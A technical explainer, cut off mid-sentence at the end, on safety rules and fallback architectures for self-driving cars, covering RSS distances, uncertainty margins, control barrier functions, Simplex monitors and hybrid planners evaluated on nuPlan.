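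When the gap becomes too short, RSS also requires the car to limit its acceleration to at most $a$ during the response time, then brake at $b_r$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A proof by induction shows that this works. Each dangerous period begins when the gap equals the safe distance, which is enough for the car to stop without a collision. The car therefore gets through that period safely, and the same reasoning applies to the next one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked version of this proof for cars in a single lane.

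The calculation takes little enough computation to repeat many times a second. The software works out an acceleration limit for each nearby car separately and obeys the strictest one, so it doesn't have to consider combinations of cars.

### What RSS guarantees and what it assumes

RSS guarantees that a car will not cause a crash, not that it will never be in one. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others on every side, can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. If everyone followed the rules, there would be no crashes. RSS is therefore a theory of blame as well as of safety. Hasuo notes that investigators could use it to decide who is liable after a collision, and that unclear liability is a serious risk for manufacturers. A company that sells self-driving technology benefits from a definition under which its car is not at fault. But under the rules, having a green light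 does not excuse a car that drives into a crash it could have avoided.

The proof depends on assumptions about other drivers, the road and the car's own sensors. One assumption is how hard the front car can brake. If it can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance in the example rises from 22 to 27 metres. An engineer who wanted to be certain would assume the front car could stop instantly, which gives 47 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged that a car keeping that distance would not fit into normal traffic, and proposed that regulators set reasonable values. Weast (2020) similarly argues in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* that an automated car required to allow for the best brakes in the world would follow every family car at the distance needed behind a race car.

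Friction matters even more. Koopman and colleagues describe a snowy road on which the front car brakes on a cleared track while the car behind has its tyres on ice slightly to one side. If the rear car could brake at only 3 m/s², it would need 58.8 metres. Slopes, bends, worn tyres and hot brakes also change the braking rate, and the car may not detect them until it brakes. For two cars at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances from 1.4 metres, when the rear car has excellent grip and the front car has little, to 727 metres, when their grip is reversed, so a fixed distance that is safe on ice would be too long to use in summer.

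The third assumption is that the car knows where other vehicles are and how fast they are moving. Weast, who worked at Intel, Mobileye's parent company, acknowledges that RSS needs accurate positions and speeds. The formula has no term for measurement error.

### Fail-safe plans and ranked rules

Other rule systems check a whole manoeuvre instead of one distance. In reachability analysis, the software calculates every position each nearby road user could reach, given limits on how hard they can brake, accelerate and steer. It accepts a new trajectory only if the car could follow the first part of it and then carry out a fail-safe plan, such as braking to a stop in its lane, without entering any of those positions. If no new trajectory passes, the car carries out the fail-safe plan from the previous check.

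The areas grow quickly. A car at 20 m/s that might brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s² could be anywhere in a 5-metre stretch after one second, and anywhere in a 20-metre stretch after two. To keep the areas manageable, Althoff and other researchers leave out behaviour for which only the other driver would be to blame, according to *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018). The resulting guarantee, similar to that of RSS, is that the car will not cause a collision in the next second or two.

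Rulebooks handle conflicts between rules. For example, if a parked van blocks the lane, the car may have to cross a solid line to get past. Engineers rank the rules and define a score for how badly a trajectory breaks each one. The planner compares trajectories on the most important rule first and uses lower-ranked rules only to break ties. This prevents a large gain in comfort from making up for a small increase in danger, which a weighted cost can allow.

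Strict ranking works poorly with probabilities, however. Two trajectories almost never have exactly the same estimated probability of collision, so the lower rules, which only break ties, would almost never matter. The planner might wait behind the van indefinitely to avoid an extra risk of one in a billion. Engineers can prevent this by treating all risks below some threshold as equal, but then they have to choose the threshold.

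### When the gap itself is uncertain

In the worked example, suppose the safe distance is 22 metres and the sensors measure a gap of 25 metres, so the car passes the safety check. If the measurement has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the true gap could be shorter than 22 metres, and the car needs a rule for how much risk of this to accept.

One option is to test a lower bound on the gap instead of the measured gap. The result then depends on the chosen confidence level, even with the same sensors and road. With 90 per cent confidence, the gap is at least 25 − 1.28 × 2 = 22.4 metres, and the car passes the test. With 99.9 per cent confidence, it is at least 25 − 3.09 × 2 = 18.8 metres, and the car must brake.

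The result also depends on the standard deviation being right, so calibration matters for a rule as well as for a planner. If the standard deviation is really 3 metres, the 90 per cent bound is 21.2 metres, and the car should have braked even at the lower level of confidence. The chance that the gap is too short is then 16 per cent, not the 7 per cent the software calculated.

The same test can be written as a chance constraint, a requirement that the probability of an unsafe event stay below a chosen level $\varepsilon$. If the true gap $d$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

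$$P(d \ge d_{\min}) \ge 1 - \varepsilon \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mu \ge d_{\min} + z_{1-\varepsilon}\,\sigma$$

where $z_{1-\varepsilon}$ is 1.28 for 90 per cent confidence and 3.09 for 99.9 per cent. The right-hand side is an ordinary following-distance rule with an extra margin that grows with the uncertainty. For a single distance, then, "plan with probabilities" and "obey a rule" can be the same instruction. In the example, the car would need to measure at least these gaps:

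| Standard deviation | 90% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 23.3 m | 24.3 m | 25.1 m |
| 2 metres | 24.6 m | 26.7 m | 28.2 m |
| 3 metres | 25.8 m | 29.0 m | 31.3 m |

Engineers can also use the formula in reverse, to work out how precise perception must be. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) proposes using perceptual uncertainty as a performance measure from which to set safety requirements. If a car is to follow at a measured 25 metres with 99.9 per cent confidence, the standard deviation of its distance estimate must be below 0.97 metres, which gives the perception team a target.

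Errors in speed can matter more than errors in distance. Near the values in the example, overestimating the front car's speed by 1 m/s makes the calculated safe distance 2.5 metres too short. Suppose the standard deviations are 2 metres for the gap and 1 m/s for the front car's speed, and the errors are independent. The combined standard deviation is then $\sqrt{2^2 + 2.5^2}$, or 3.2 metres. The 90 per cent margin grows to 4.1 metres, which is more than the 3 metres the car had to spare, so it now has to brake.

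A 10 per cent chance of an unsafe gap is much less alarming than a 10 per cent chance of a crash, because a crash also requires the front car to brake about as hard as the rule allows for and the rear car to respond as badly as the rule allows for. The margin for sensor error is added to a distance that already covers this worst case, so requiring high confidence that the gap is safe can make the car more cautious than its stated risk level suggests. Calculating the actual risk would require estimating how likely the front car is to behave in different ways, and RSS was designed to avoid such estimates.

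Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, extended this idea to the whole zone that RSS keeps clear around the car. They set a risk threshold and made the zone large enough that the probability of it being smaller than RSS would require with perfect perception stays below that threshold.

### Larger obstacles and tighter barriers

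Several methods from 2026 vary the margin while the car drives. In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) vary it with response time, which increases when their car sends its trajectory planning to a remote computer. In one example, the response time is 0.5 seconds with the car's own computer and 1 second with the remote one, and switching back takes 0.1 seconds. The safe distances are then 22.0 metres for local planning, 24.8 metres for local planning plus the switch, and 36.3 metres for remote planning. Above 36.3 metres, the car can use the remote computer freely. Between 24.8 and 36.3 metres, it can continue to do so but prepares to switch back. Below 24.8 metres, it switches back and brakes. Dehler and colleagues tested the method in simulation and in a real car.

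Other methods change the size of the obstacles. The planner in *Not All Uncertainty Matters* receives a Gaussian distribution for the position of each detected object. It enlarges the object's outline by a radius $r$, chosen so that

$$P\big(\max(|\Delta x|, |\Delta y|) \le r\big) = \eta$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the position errors in the two horizontal directions and $\eta$ is the required confidence. If both errors have a standard deviation of half a metre, 95 per cent confidence requires a radius of 1.12 metres. The planner then treats the larger outline as solid. What the engineers really want is a low probability of collision along the whole trajectory, but that is too slow to compute directly, so they use the enlarged outline as a substitute.

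A margin that widens with uncertainty is useful only if the uncertainty grows when the errors do. On KITTI, a standard set of recorded road scenes, the mean error rose from 0.129 in the group of objects with the lowest uncertainty to 0.488 in the group with the highest, on a scale from 0 for a perfectly placed outline to 1 for one that misses the object. But the correlation between uncertainty and error for individual objects was only 0.41, so many objects get a margin that is too large or too small, even though the margins are sensible on average.

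*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) takes the opposite approach, keeping the controller's rules unchanged and correcting the perception system's output before the controller uses it. The controller is one that would be safe with perfect perception. Rain and fog can increase errors in the estimated distance to the car ahead. Subtracting 3 metres from that estimate has the same effect as adding 3 metres to the following distance.

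None of these margins helps when the sensors miss an object completely, because the car has no detected object to put a margin around. Weast proposes building two independent sensing systems, such as one with cameras and one with radar and lidar. If each has a 2 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail together is 4 in 10 billion. That figure comes from multiplying the two probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent, and heavy snow or an oddly shaped object could cause both systems to fail at once.

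A control barrier function applies a similar idea to the car's movements from one moment to the next. Engineers choose a quantity $h$ that is positive when the car is safe and zero at the edge of safety, such as the squared distance to another car minus the squared minimum distance. In a simple form, the rule is

$$h_{k+1} \ge (1-\lambda)\,h_k$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the car can use up at most a tenth of its remaining margin in each time step, so it can approach the edge but never cross it. When the planner proposes an action that breaks the rule, the software substitutes the closest action that satisfies it.

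Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, made the barrier depend on how unsure the learned planner is. An ensemble of five networks predicts how well an action will turn out, and the software combines their disagreement with the spread of the bad outcomes they predict. Leaving aside a learned correction for modelling errors, the rule becomes

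$$h_{k+1} \ge (1-\lambda)\,h_k - \delta(\sigma)$$

The adjustment $\delta$ is positive, which loosens the rule, when the uncertainty $\sigma$ is below its 95th percentile. Above that level it is negative and tightens the rule, and beyond the 97.5th percentile it does so twice as steeply. They tested the method in simulation at junctions without traffic lights. They used two types of barrier, so some results have two figures:

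| Version | Reached destination | Got stuck | Collision or other violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, no barrier | 89.4% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| Fixed barrier | 9.2% and 8.9% | 86.2% and 82.4% | 4.6% and 8.7% |
| Barrier that varies with uncertainty | 92.3% and 91.7% | 3.2% and 2.9% | 4.5% and 5.8% |

The fixed barriers did very badly, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to them because the planners trained with their barriers switched on, and a car that hardly moves gets little experience of crossing junctions. A fixed barrier might do better around a planner that had already learned to drive. It is more informative to compare the variable barrier with no barrier. The variable barrier roughly halved the violations, but still left about one violation in every 20 trips.

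The variable barrier also weakens the guarantee. When $h$ is zero, the original rule forbids any further approach, but a positive $\delta$ allows it. Crossing the boundary does not mean a collision, because the boundary includes a safety buffer, but the proof that the car never crosses it no longer holds. The rule is loose in about 95 per cent of situations. A margin that only widens keeps the original guarantee, but one that also shrinks when the network is confident depends on that confidence being justified.

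### When the car cannot tell what an object is

Uncertainty about an object's class is harder to turn into a safety margin. A shape beside the road could be a parked car or a person about to cross. The average of their expected movements matches neither, as with a driver who might turn or go straight.

*PURSS* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) extended RSS to uncertain perception. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), its test compares the actions that are safe according to the car's perception with those that are safe according to a trusted reference view of the same scene. Perception creates a risk if any action is safe according to the first but not the second. Mistaking a distant tree for a lamp post creates no risk under this test, because the same actions are safe in either case.

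A car on the road has no reference view. The cautious way to pass the test is to allow only the actions that are safe for every class the object might plausibly belong to:

$$A_{\text{allowed}} = \bigcap_{c\,\in\,C} A(c)$$

Here $A(c)$ is the set of safe actions if the object belongs to class $c$, and $C$ is the list of plausible classes. Suppose the software gives a shape a 60 per cent probability of being a parked car, 25 per cent of being roadside equipment, 12 per cent of being a cyclist and 3 per cent of being a pedestrian. If the car acts only on the most probable class, it can keep its speed. A list that covers at least 90 per cent of the probability also includes the cyclist, so the car has to slow down. That list still leaves out the pedestrian, who would suffer most in a crash.

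This suggests giving some weight to harm as well as probability. Related work by Salay and others, covered in the same review, measures how much a perception error worsens the worst possible outcome. Mistaking a pedestrian for a car scores badly if it permits a dangerous action, while mistaking a car for a pedestrian may only cause a delay.

The Uber crash in Tempe was partly a failure of this kind. The NTSB found that the software kept changing the woman's label and planned for only one class at a time. The car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was roughly 100 metres away and travelling at about 40 miles per hour. With the braking rate and response time from the worked example, it could have stopped in 36 metres, a distance it covers in two seconds at that speed. A rule that kept "bicycle" among the plausible classes would have left more than three seconds to spare.

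But a rule that treated every unclear object beside the road as a possible cyclist would make the car brake constantly. Unlike a stationary object, she was moving steadily across the road, and the software could have measured that without a label if it had kept her earlier positions. Weast proposes a similar safeguard for objects whose class keeps changing. The car would use parameters for the reasonable worst case, so that it is safe whichever label is right.

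The labels also affected the final seconds. According to *Blind Spot*, an account of the investigation by the education company DeepLearning.AI, 1.5 seconds before impact the software planned a swerve that treated her as stationary. It then identified a moving bicycle and abandoned the plan. Uber had disabled emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically, so the car only slowed gradually. It alerted the operator about 0.2 seconds before impact. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had reduced its crews to a single operator less than five months before the crash.

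Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking shows how a design decision can invalidate a safety calculation. In RSS, such a delay is part of the response time, and raising that time from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds in the worked example increases the safe following distance from 22 to 51 metres. A car with the delay that still used 22 metres would always satisfy its rule, but the proof would no longer apply to it.

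A list of plausible classes also fails when it omits the right class. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* describes a detector that flags an object as unknown when its confidence falls below a threshold. In tests with types of object it had never seen, the detector flagged 61 per cent of the objects. The other 39 per cent got confident scores, so a rule that adds caution only when confidence is low would have treated them as familiar.

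### Proofs and probabilities

Koopman and colleagues considered putting probability distributions into the RSS equations but decided against it, arguing that this could remove much of the benefit of having a proof. RSS is attractive because it comes with a theorem that the car will not hit the one in front. With distributions, the theorem would show only that the car probably will not, and that probability would depend on sensor statistics that no theorem covers.

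They were just as critical of the usual alternative, in which engineers choose fixed "worst" values that are only probably right. They wrote that this "simply buries the problem". One example is the front car's braking limit of 8 m/s². If 2 per cent of cars can brake harder than that, the fixed rule is valid for 98 per cent of the front cars it is applied to. It is then as probabilistic as a chance constraint, but with an unstated probability.

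This reply is convincing but limited. The theorem rules out a collision if the gap is long enough and the assumptions are true. Engineers can still prove this when they describe the gap with a distribution, and then estimate how often the conditions hold. A fixed margin needs the same estimate, because no real sensor is exact. The proof is also useful after a crash, since it limits the search to the assumptions that could have failed.

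The objection is stronger when the required probability is extremely small. For a one-in-a-billion chance of an unsafe gap, the Gaussian formula gives a margin of six standard deviations, or 12 metres in the worked example. That margin is correct only if the errors remain Gaussian that far from the average, and checking this would take billions of measurements. But a sensor might occasionally confuse the car ahead with a different one and be wrong by 30 metres. If that happens once in 10,000 measurements, a 12-metre margin cannot bring the risk much below one in 10,000.

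Koopman and colleagues proposed separating safety proofs from probability estimates. Engineers would divide the conditions in which a car may drive into many small regions, such as flat dry road or steep hills with ice. Each region would have strict limits on friction, braking and other factors, and engineers would prove that the rules are safe within those limits. The car would use probability only to decide which region it is in, and it could consider indirect evidence. If a ball rolls into the street, a child is more likely to follow, so the car would switch to a region with a much lower speed. It would make a similar switch before a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if it had seen no ice.

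In practice this is a variable margin that changes in steps. Its advantage over a continuous margin is that the number of regions is limited, so engineers can test the worst case in each one on a track. The remaining danger is that the car applies the margin for the wrong region. At 25 m/s, the calculated safe distance behind a car with good brakes is about 40 metres if the rear car also has good grip and 695 metres if it is on ice. A car that mistakes ice for dry road could therefore follow much too closely, because the proof that its distance is safe holds only for dry road. Koopman and colleagues acknowledged that their proposal could look like moving the uncertainty around, and they left the mathematics of switching between regions for future work.

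## Rule-based checks and fallbacks around a learned planner

A safety rule can show that a trajectory is unacceptable, but the car then needs another one to follow. Engineers who put rules around a learned planner therefore need a test for when to overrule it and a fallback that drives when the planner's trajectory fails that test.

The two main designs are a verifier and a confidence switch. The verifier tests every trajectory, however confident the learned planner is. The confidence switch estimates how reliable the learned planner is in the current scene, without checking the trajectory, and hands control to a simpler planner if the estimate is too low.

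Suppose a lorry lies on its side across the lane, and the training data contained nothing like it. The verifier rejects the learned planner's trajectory if it would hit the detected lorry, but accepts it if the planner proposes to stop. A confidence switch that is good at detecting unfamiliar scenes would hand over control whatever the planner proposes. On an ordinary street, a verifier can still reject a trajectory that clips a parked car, but a confidence switch will probably do nothing because the scene is familiar.

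| | Verifier | Confidence switch |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The proposed trajectory, detected objects and their forecasts, often a map | The scene, or the network's internal description of it |
| Decision | Does the trajectory break a rule? | Is the confidence score below a threshold? |
| Output | The same trajectory, or a fallback | Control by the learned planner, or by a simpler one |
| Typical miss | A danger that perception or the forecast leaves out | A bad trajectory in a familiar-looking scene |
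| Typical false alarm | The forecast wrongly predicts a collision | The learned planner is coping well with a strange scene |

### The Simplex architecture

The idea of switching to a simpler controller comes from the Simplex architecture, developed for factories and defence systems. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, described plants that kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could stop production. Simplex lets engineers install new software while the plant is running, and keeps a trusted safety controller ready to take over. In one demonstration, audience members could insert bugs into software that was balancing an inverted pendulum, but the bugs could not make the control worse than it had been before the change.

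*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies the Simplex architecture to deep learning. The architecture has three parts: a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between the two controllers.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify and a slow one they have proved correct. It is easy to check whether a list is in order, so they can use the fast program's answer if it is correct and on time, and the slow program's answer otherwise.

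Control commands are harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. The monitor therefore checks whether the command would leave the physical system in a state that the simple controller could still handle. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated control software normally flies the aircraft but should keep it within conditions that a simpler controller, based on the 747's, can manage.

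*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. The monitor has to switch to that controller before the system leaves the recoverable states. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s². If the software makes a decision every tenth of a second, the car covers 2 metres between decisions, so the monitor must switch while at least 27 metres remain. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop, so switching at 27 metres would be too late.

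The Simplex monitor checks the state of the physical system, not the complex controller's confidence. Its test is therefore closer to a verifier's than to a confidence switch's, although Simplex and a confidence switch both hand control from one complete controller to another.

### SafetyNet

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, put a verifier around a planner that had learned from 300 hours of human driving. They worked at Level 5, a self-driving division of Toyota. Their verifier checked each trajectory for:

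- physical feasibility, with limits on quantities such as acceleration and curvature
- legality, including red lights, stop signs, right of way and the edge of the road
- collisions with the forecast positions of other road users, and gaps that were too short in distance or time.

If a trajectory failed the checks, the software generated alternatives that followed the lane while keeping a steady speed, keeping a distance from the car ahead or making an emergency stop. It ran the same checks on these and chose the acceptable one closest to the original trajectory.

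In simulation, the verifier cut collisions by 95 per cent, from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles, and uncomfortable braking by 92 per cent. But the car lagged well behind the recorded human driver 29.5 per cent more often.

The learned planner was weak by today's standards. Without the verifier, it collided about once every 11 miles, although Vitelli and colleagues counted passing within 5 centimetres of an obstacle or road edge as a collision. It cut corners and misjudged the size of large vehicles such as buses, errors that simple geometric checks can catch. The verifier missed other errors. In one simulated case, it accepted a trajectory close to the lane line just before an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. No rule limited how close the car could get to the line, and the fallback could not restore a comfortable distance.

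Vitelli and colleagues also drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The fallback was in control for about 7.9 per cent of the driving time.

### nuPlan and PDM-Closed

Later researchers could compare planners on nuPlan, which turns 1,300 hours of recorded driving into 15-second simulations. In non-reactive tests, other road users repeat their recorded movements. In reactive tests, other vehicles adjust their speed to the traffic. Each scenario gets a score from 0 to 100:

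$$\text{score} = 100 \times \prod_i m_i \times \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The terms $s_j$ measure progress, comfort, time to collision and compliance with the speed limit, with weights $w_j$. The multipliers $m_i$ penalize at-fault collisions, leaving the road, driving against traffic and making no progress. An at-fault collision with a vehicle usually reduces the score for the whole scenario to zero.

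An average score of 94 could therefore mean that the car drove slightly uncomfortably everywhere, or drove perfectly in 94 per cent of scenarios and crashed in the rest. Collision counts are a better measure of safety. nuPlan also gives the planner a detailed map and treats the recorded positions of objects as exact, so it leaves out most of the perception problems a real car has.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that a rule more than twenty years old beat every learned planner they tested. The rule, the Intelligent Driver Model, keeps the car on the centre line of its lane and sets its acceleration:

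$$\text{acceleration} = a\,\big[\,1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^*/s)^{2}\,\big]$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead and $s^*$ the safety margin. Engineers choose the acceleration limit $a$ and the exponent $\delta$. The car accelerates until it approaches its target speed or the gap shrinks towards the margin. This rule scored 77 in reactive tests, while the best learned planner in the comparison scored 72.

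Dauner and colleagues then extended it into a planner called PDM-Closed, which works in four steps:

1. Forecast that every other road user will keep its current speed and direction.
2. Generate 15 trajectories by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane.
3. Simulate each trajectory for four seconds and score it for compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort.
4. Follow the best one, or make an emergency stop if even that one would collide within two seconds.

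PDM-Closed scored 92 on nuPlan, and a version with a learned add-on won the 2023 nuPlan competition. But PDM-Closed's scoring function closely resembles nuPlan's, so part of its success comes from optimising for the test.

### Mosaic

In *Mosaic*, Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) combined PDM-Closed with FlowDrive, a learned planner that turns random noise into trajectories. The version of FlowDrive they used also applies some hand-written processing to the network's output. They tested the combination on Val14, a standard set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios of 14 types.

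At every time step, each of the two planners proposes a trajectory. A shared verifier projects all other road users forward at their current velocity and rejects any trajectory that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds. If both trajectories pass, a scoring function chooses between them. If only one passes, the car follows it. If both fail, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

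The original planners already had a similar check, but it worked only below 5 m/s and braked at just 4.05 m/s². Mosaic applies the check at every speed and brakes almost twice as hard. To see why the braking matters, suppose a car travelling at speed $v$ is $T$ seconds from a stationary obstacle. If it can brake at rate $b$ without delay, it stops in time only if

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} \le vT, \quad\text{or}\quad v \le 2bT$$

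With two seconds of warning, the gentler brake is enough up to 16 m/s (58 km/h) and the harder one up to 32 m/s (115 km/h), if the road has enough grip.

The results in reactive tests were:

| Configuration | At-fault collisions | Scenarios scoring zero | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, original | 25 | 35 | 92.18 |
| FlowDrive, original | 25 | 32 | 92.96 |
| Both planners, no verifier | 40 | 38 | 92.82 |
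| PDM-Closed, shared verifier | 17 | 28 | 92.37 |
| FlowDrive, shared verifier | 15 | 23 | 93.37 |
| Both planners, shared verifier | 16 | 17 | 94.18 |

Collisions fell from 40 with no verifier to 16 with the new one, compared with 25 under a verifier with a less strict check and a gentler brake. Adding a second planner did not reduce collisions. Each planner did about as well alone with the new verifier, and Le Large and colleagues treat the differences between 15, 16 and 17 collisions as noise. The second planner did improve the average score and reduce the number of scenarios scoring zero. For comparison, GIGAFLOW, a planner that learned entirely in simulated traffic, scored 93.8.

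Le Large and colleagues attributed ten of the 16 remaining collisions to the nuPlan benchmark: five scenarios start in a collision or just before an unavoidable one, and five contain false or unstable detections that nuPlan counts as real objects. In two more, another vehicle caused the crash but nuPlan counted it as the self-driving car's fault. The last four reflect the limits of the constant-velocity forecast and noise in the perception data. If no planner could have avoided the first ten, each original planner's 25 collisions presumably include them too. Excluding them would leave 15 collisions for each original planner and 6 with the new verifier, a larger relative reduction than from 25 to 16.

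The verifier makes one constant-velocity forecast for each road user and accepts or rejects each proposed trajectory without using learned uncertainty, including either planner's confidence. In one scene, a vehicle turned left across the car's path, and the verifier rejected both proposals in time for the car to brake. But until an oncoming vehicle starts to turn, the verifier predicts that it will go straight. Making several forecasts for each road user could give an earlier warning, but engineers would then have to decide how probable a collision must be before the verifier rejects a trajectory.

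Having two planners also reduced the need for emergency stops. PDM-Closed failed the check in 0.45 per cent of time steps and FlowDrive in 0.37 per cent, but both failed in only 0.12 per cent, or 197 of 166,806 steps. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed in about three steps. A scene that is difficult for one planner is often difficult for the other, and a single wrong forecast can cause the verifier to reject both plans.

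### Scenes outside the usual tests

The interPlan benchmark adds situations such as crashed cars, construction zones and jaywalkers to nuPlan scenes. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) reports that PDM-Closed had the best overall score on the benchmark, but only 42 per cent. In ten scenarios where PDM-Closed had to overtake a parked car, it succeeded only in the easiest, which had no oncoming traffic. It also did worse with jaywalkers than the simple Intelligent Driver Model, and in one scene it avoided a collision by swerving around pedestrians at high speed.

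Le Large and colleagues tested Mosaic on 80 of these scenarios, ten of each type:

| Scenario type | PDM-Closed | FlowDrive | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed cars | 0.0 | 0.0 | 29.8 |
| Construction zone | 18.1 | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| Overtaking a parked vehicle | 9.2 | 26.6 | 26.9 |
| Edging past a parked vehicle | 73.8 | 82.4 | 81.5 |
| Jaywalking pedestrian | 53.6 | 78.4 | 86.2 |
| Lane change, light traffic | 62.3 | 68.0 | 65.1 |
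| Lane change, medium traffic | 61.2 | 41.0 | 62.0 |
| Lane change, heavy traffic | 61.7 | 38.6 | 63.0 |
| All | 42.7 | 44.1 | 54.1 |

For most types, Mosaic scored about as well as the better of its two planners. The exception was crashed cars, where each planner scored zero alone but the two together scored 29.8. Switching partway through can apparently get the car past an obstacle that neither planner can pass alone. The 29.8 average could come from about three successes in ten attempts, yet it accounts for 3.7 points of Mosaic's 10-point lead over FlowDrive, so much of the lead depends on a handful of simulations. A score of 54 is also poor, and it measures overall driving quality, not only collisions.

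### RuleFuser

*RuleFuser* (Patrikar, Veer and colleagues, 2024) adjusts how much the rules count according to how familiar the network is with a scene. This is a gradual version of the confidence switch. The software generates a set of candidate trajectories, and two planners assess them.

The rule-based planner ranks the candidates using seven rules, with avoiding collisions first and staying aligned with the route last. It converts the results into probabilities $p_k$ and multiplies them by a fixed number of votes, $N_{\text{rule}}$. The learned planner gives each candidate $n_k$ votes, which represent how much evidence the training data provides for it. It estimates this evidence with a density-based method, so an unfamiliar scene gets fewer votes. The final probability of candidate $k$ is its share of all the votes:

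$$q_k = \frac{N_{\text{rule}}\,p_k + n_k}{\sum_j \left(N_{\text{rule}}\,p_j + n_j\right)}$$

The car follows the candidate with the highest probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rules give 80 votes to yielding and 20 to going, while the network favours going by nine to one.

| | Yield | Go | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 80 | 20 | |
| Network, familiar scene | 100 | 900 | Go, with 84% of all votes |
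| Network, unfamiliar scene | 2 | 18 | Yield, with 68% of all votes |

The network's preference is the same in both scenes, but in the unfamiliar one there is too little evidence for it to outweigh the rules. Engineers can change $N_{\text{rule}}$ without retraining the network.

Patrikar and colleagues trained the network in one city and tested it in another:

| Test | Planner | Collisions | Left the road | Safety score (lower is better) |
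|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in Boston, tested in Singapore | Learned | 0.59% | 0.45% | 0.55 |
| | Rule-based | 0.36% | 0.01% | 0.25 |
| | RuleFuser | 0.34% | 0.01% | 0.23 |
| Trained in Singapore, tested in Boston | Learned | 1.05% | 0.15% | 0.75 |
| | Rule-based | 1.12% | 0.03% | 0.76 |
| | RuleFuser | 0.90% | 0.03% | 0.61 |

RuleFuser improved the safety score over the learned planner by a reported average of 38 per cent, with gains of 58 per cent in Singapore and 19 per cent in Boston. In Singapore, the rule-based planner alone achieved nearly all of the gain. The Boston result is better evidence for combining the two planners, because RuleFuser clearly beat both there.

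In Boston, the rule-based planner collided more often than the learned one, even though the learned one had never trained there. Patrikar and colleagues traced the rule-based planner's collisions to its constant-velocity forecast. In one example, it moved forward too slowly and was hit from behind by a recorded vehicle, which couldn't react to it as a real driver might have by slowing down. All of these tests scored three-second plans against recorded traffic, and they left closed-loop tests for future work.

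The evidence estimate was also uneven. It fell by about two-thirds when the network trained in Boston was tested in Singapore, but by only about a fifth when the network trained in Singapore was tested in Boston, although both moves changed the side of the road that traffic drove on. Still, weighting the rules by evidence gave a better trade-off between safety and human-like driving than mixing the two planners in fixed proportions.

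### Hybrids after RuleFuser

Some newer hybrids instead use rules for routine driving and a learned planner for difficult scenes. *SAH-Drive* (2025) adds a learned trajectory generator to PDM-Closed and switches between them based on trajectory scores and the type of scenario. In its example runs, the learned planner was active 6.7 per cent of the time in a regular scenario and 43.3 per cent in a rare one. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes a similar hybrid, in which PDM-Closed drives by default and a planner trained by reinforcement learning helps when PDM-Closed can't find a valid manoeuvre.

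Rules can also fail in situations they weren't designed for. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, so it may wait indefinitely behind an obstacle that a learned planner could pass. A rule may easily handle a scene that is unusual for a network, such as an odd object in the road that the car only has to stop for. But if the car has to get around several crashed vehicles, simple rules may offer no way through.

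In *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026) argue against using uncertainty to trigger a fallback planner. They write that methods based on novelty or uncertainty scores often rely on the assumption that a network is always reliable or always unreliable in a given situation, which may not be true. Their software instead calculates the risk along the learned planner's trajectory, using nearby objects, lane markings and right-of-way rules. If the highest risk exceeds a threshold, the software switches to a planner that searches for a low-risk path.

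In 160 simulated encounters with a car or ambulance running a red light, the learned planner alone hit the other vehicle 48 times, and the hybrid, which adds a fallback to that planner, hit it 5 times. But the fallback caused 7 collisions with trees or fences, which the learned planner never hit. A newer learned planner without a fallback hit the other vehicle 8 times and nothing else, so it had fewer collisions in total than the hybrid. The hybrid's risk calculation used some perfect information from the simulator, and the system ran slower than real time.

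### False alarms

Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of dangerous decisions and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of safe ones. If 1 in 100,000 decisions is dangerous, the probability that an alarm is right is

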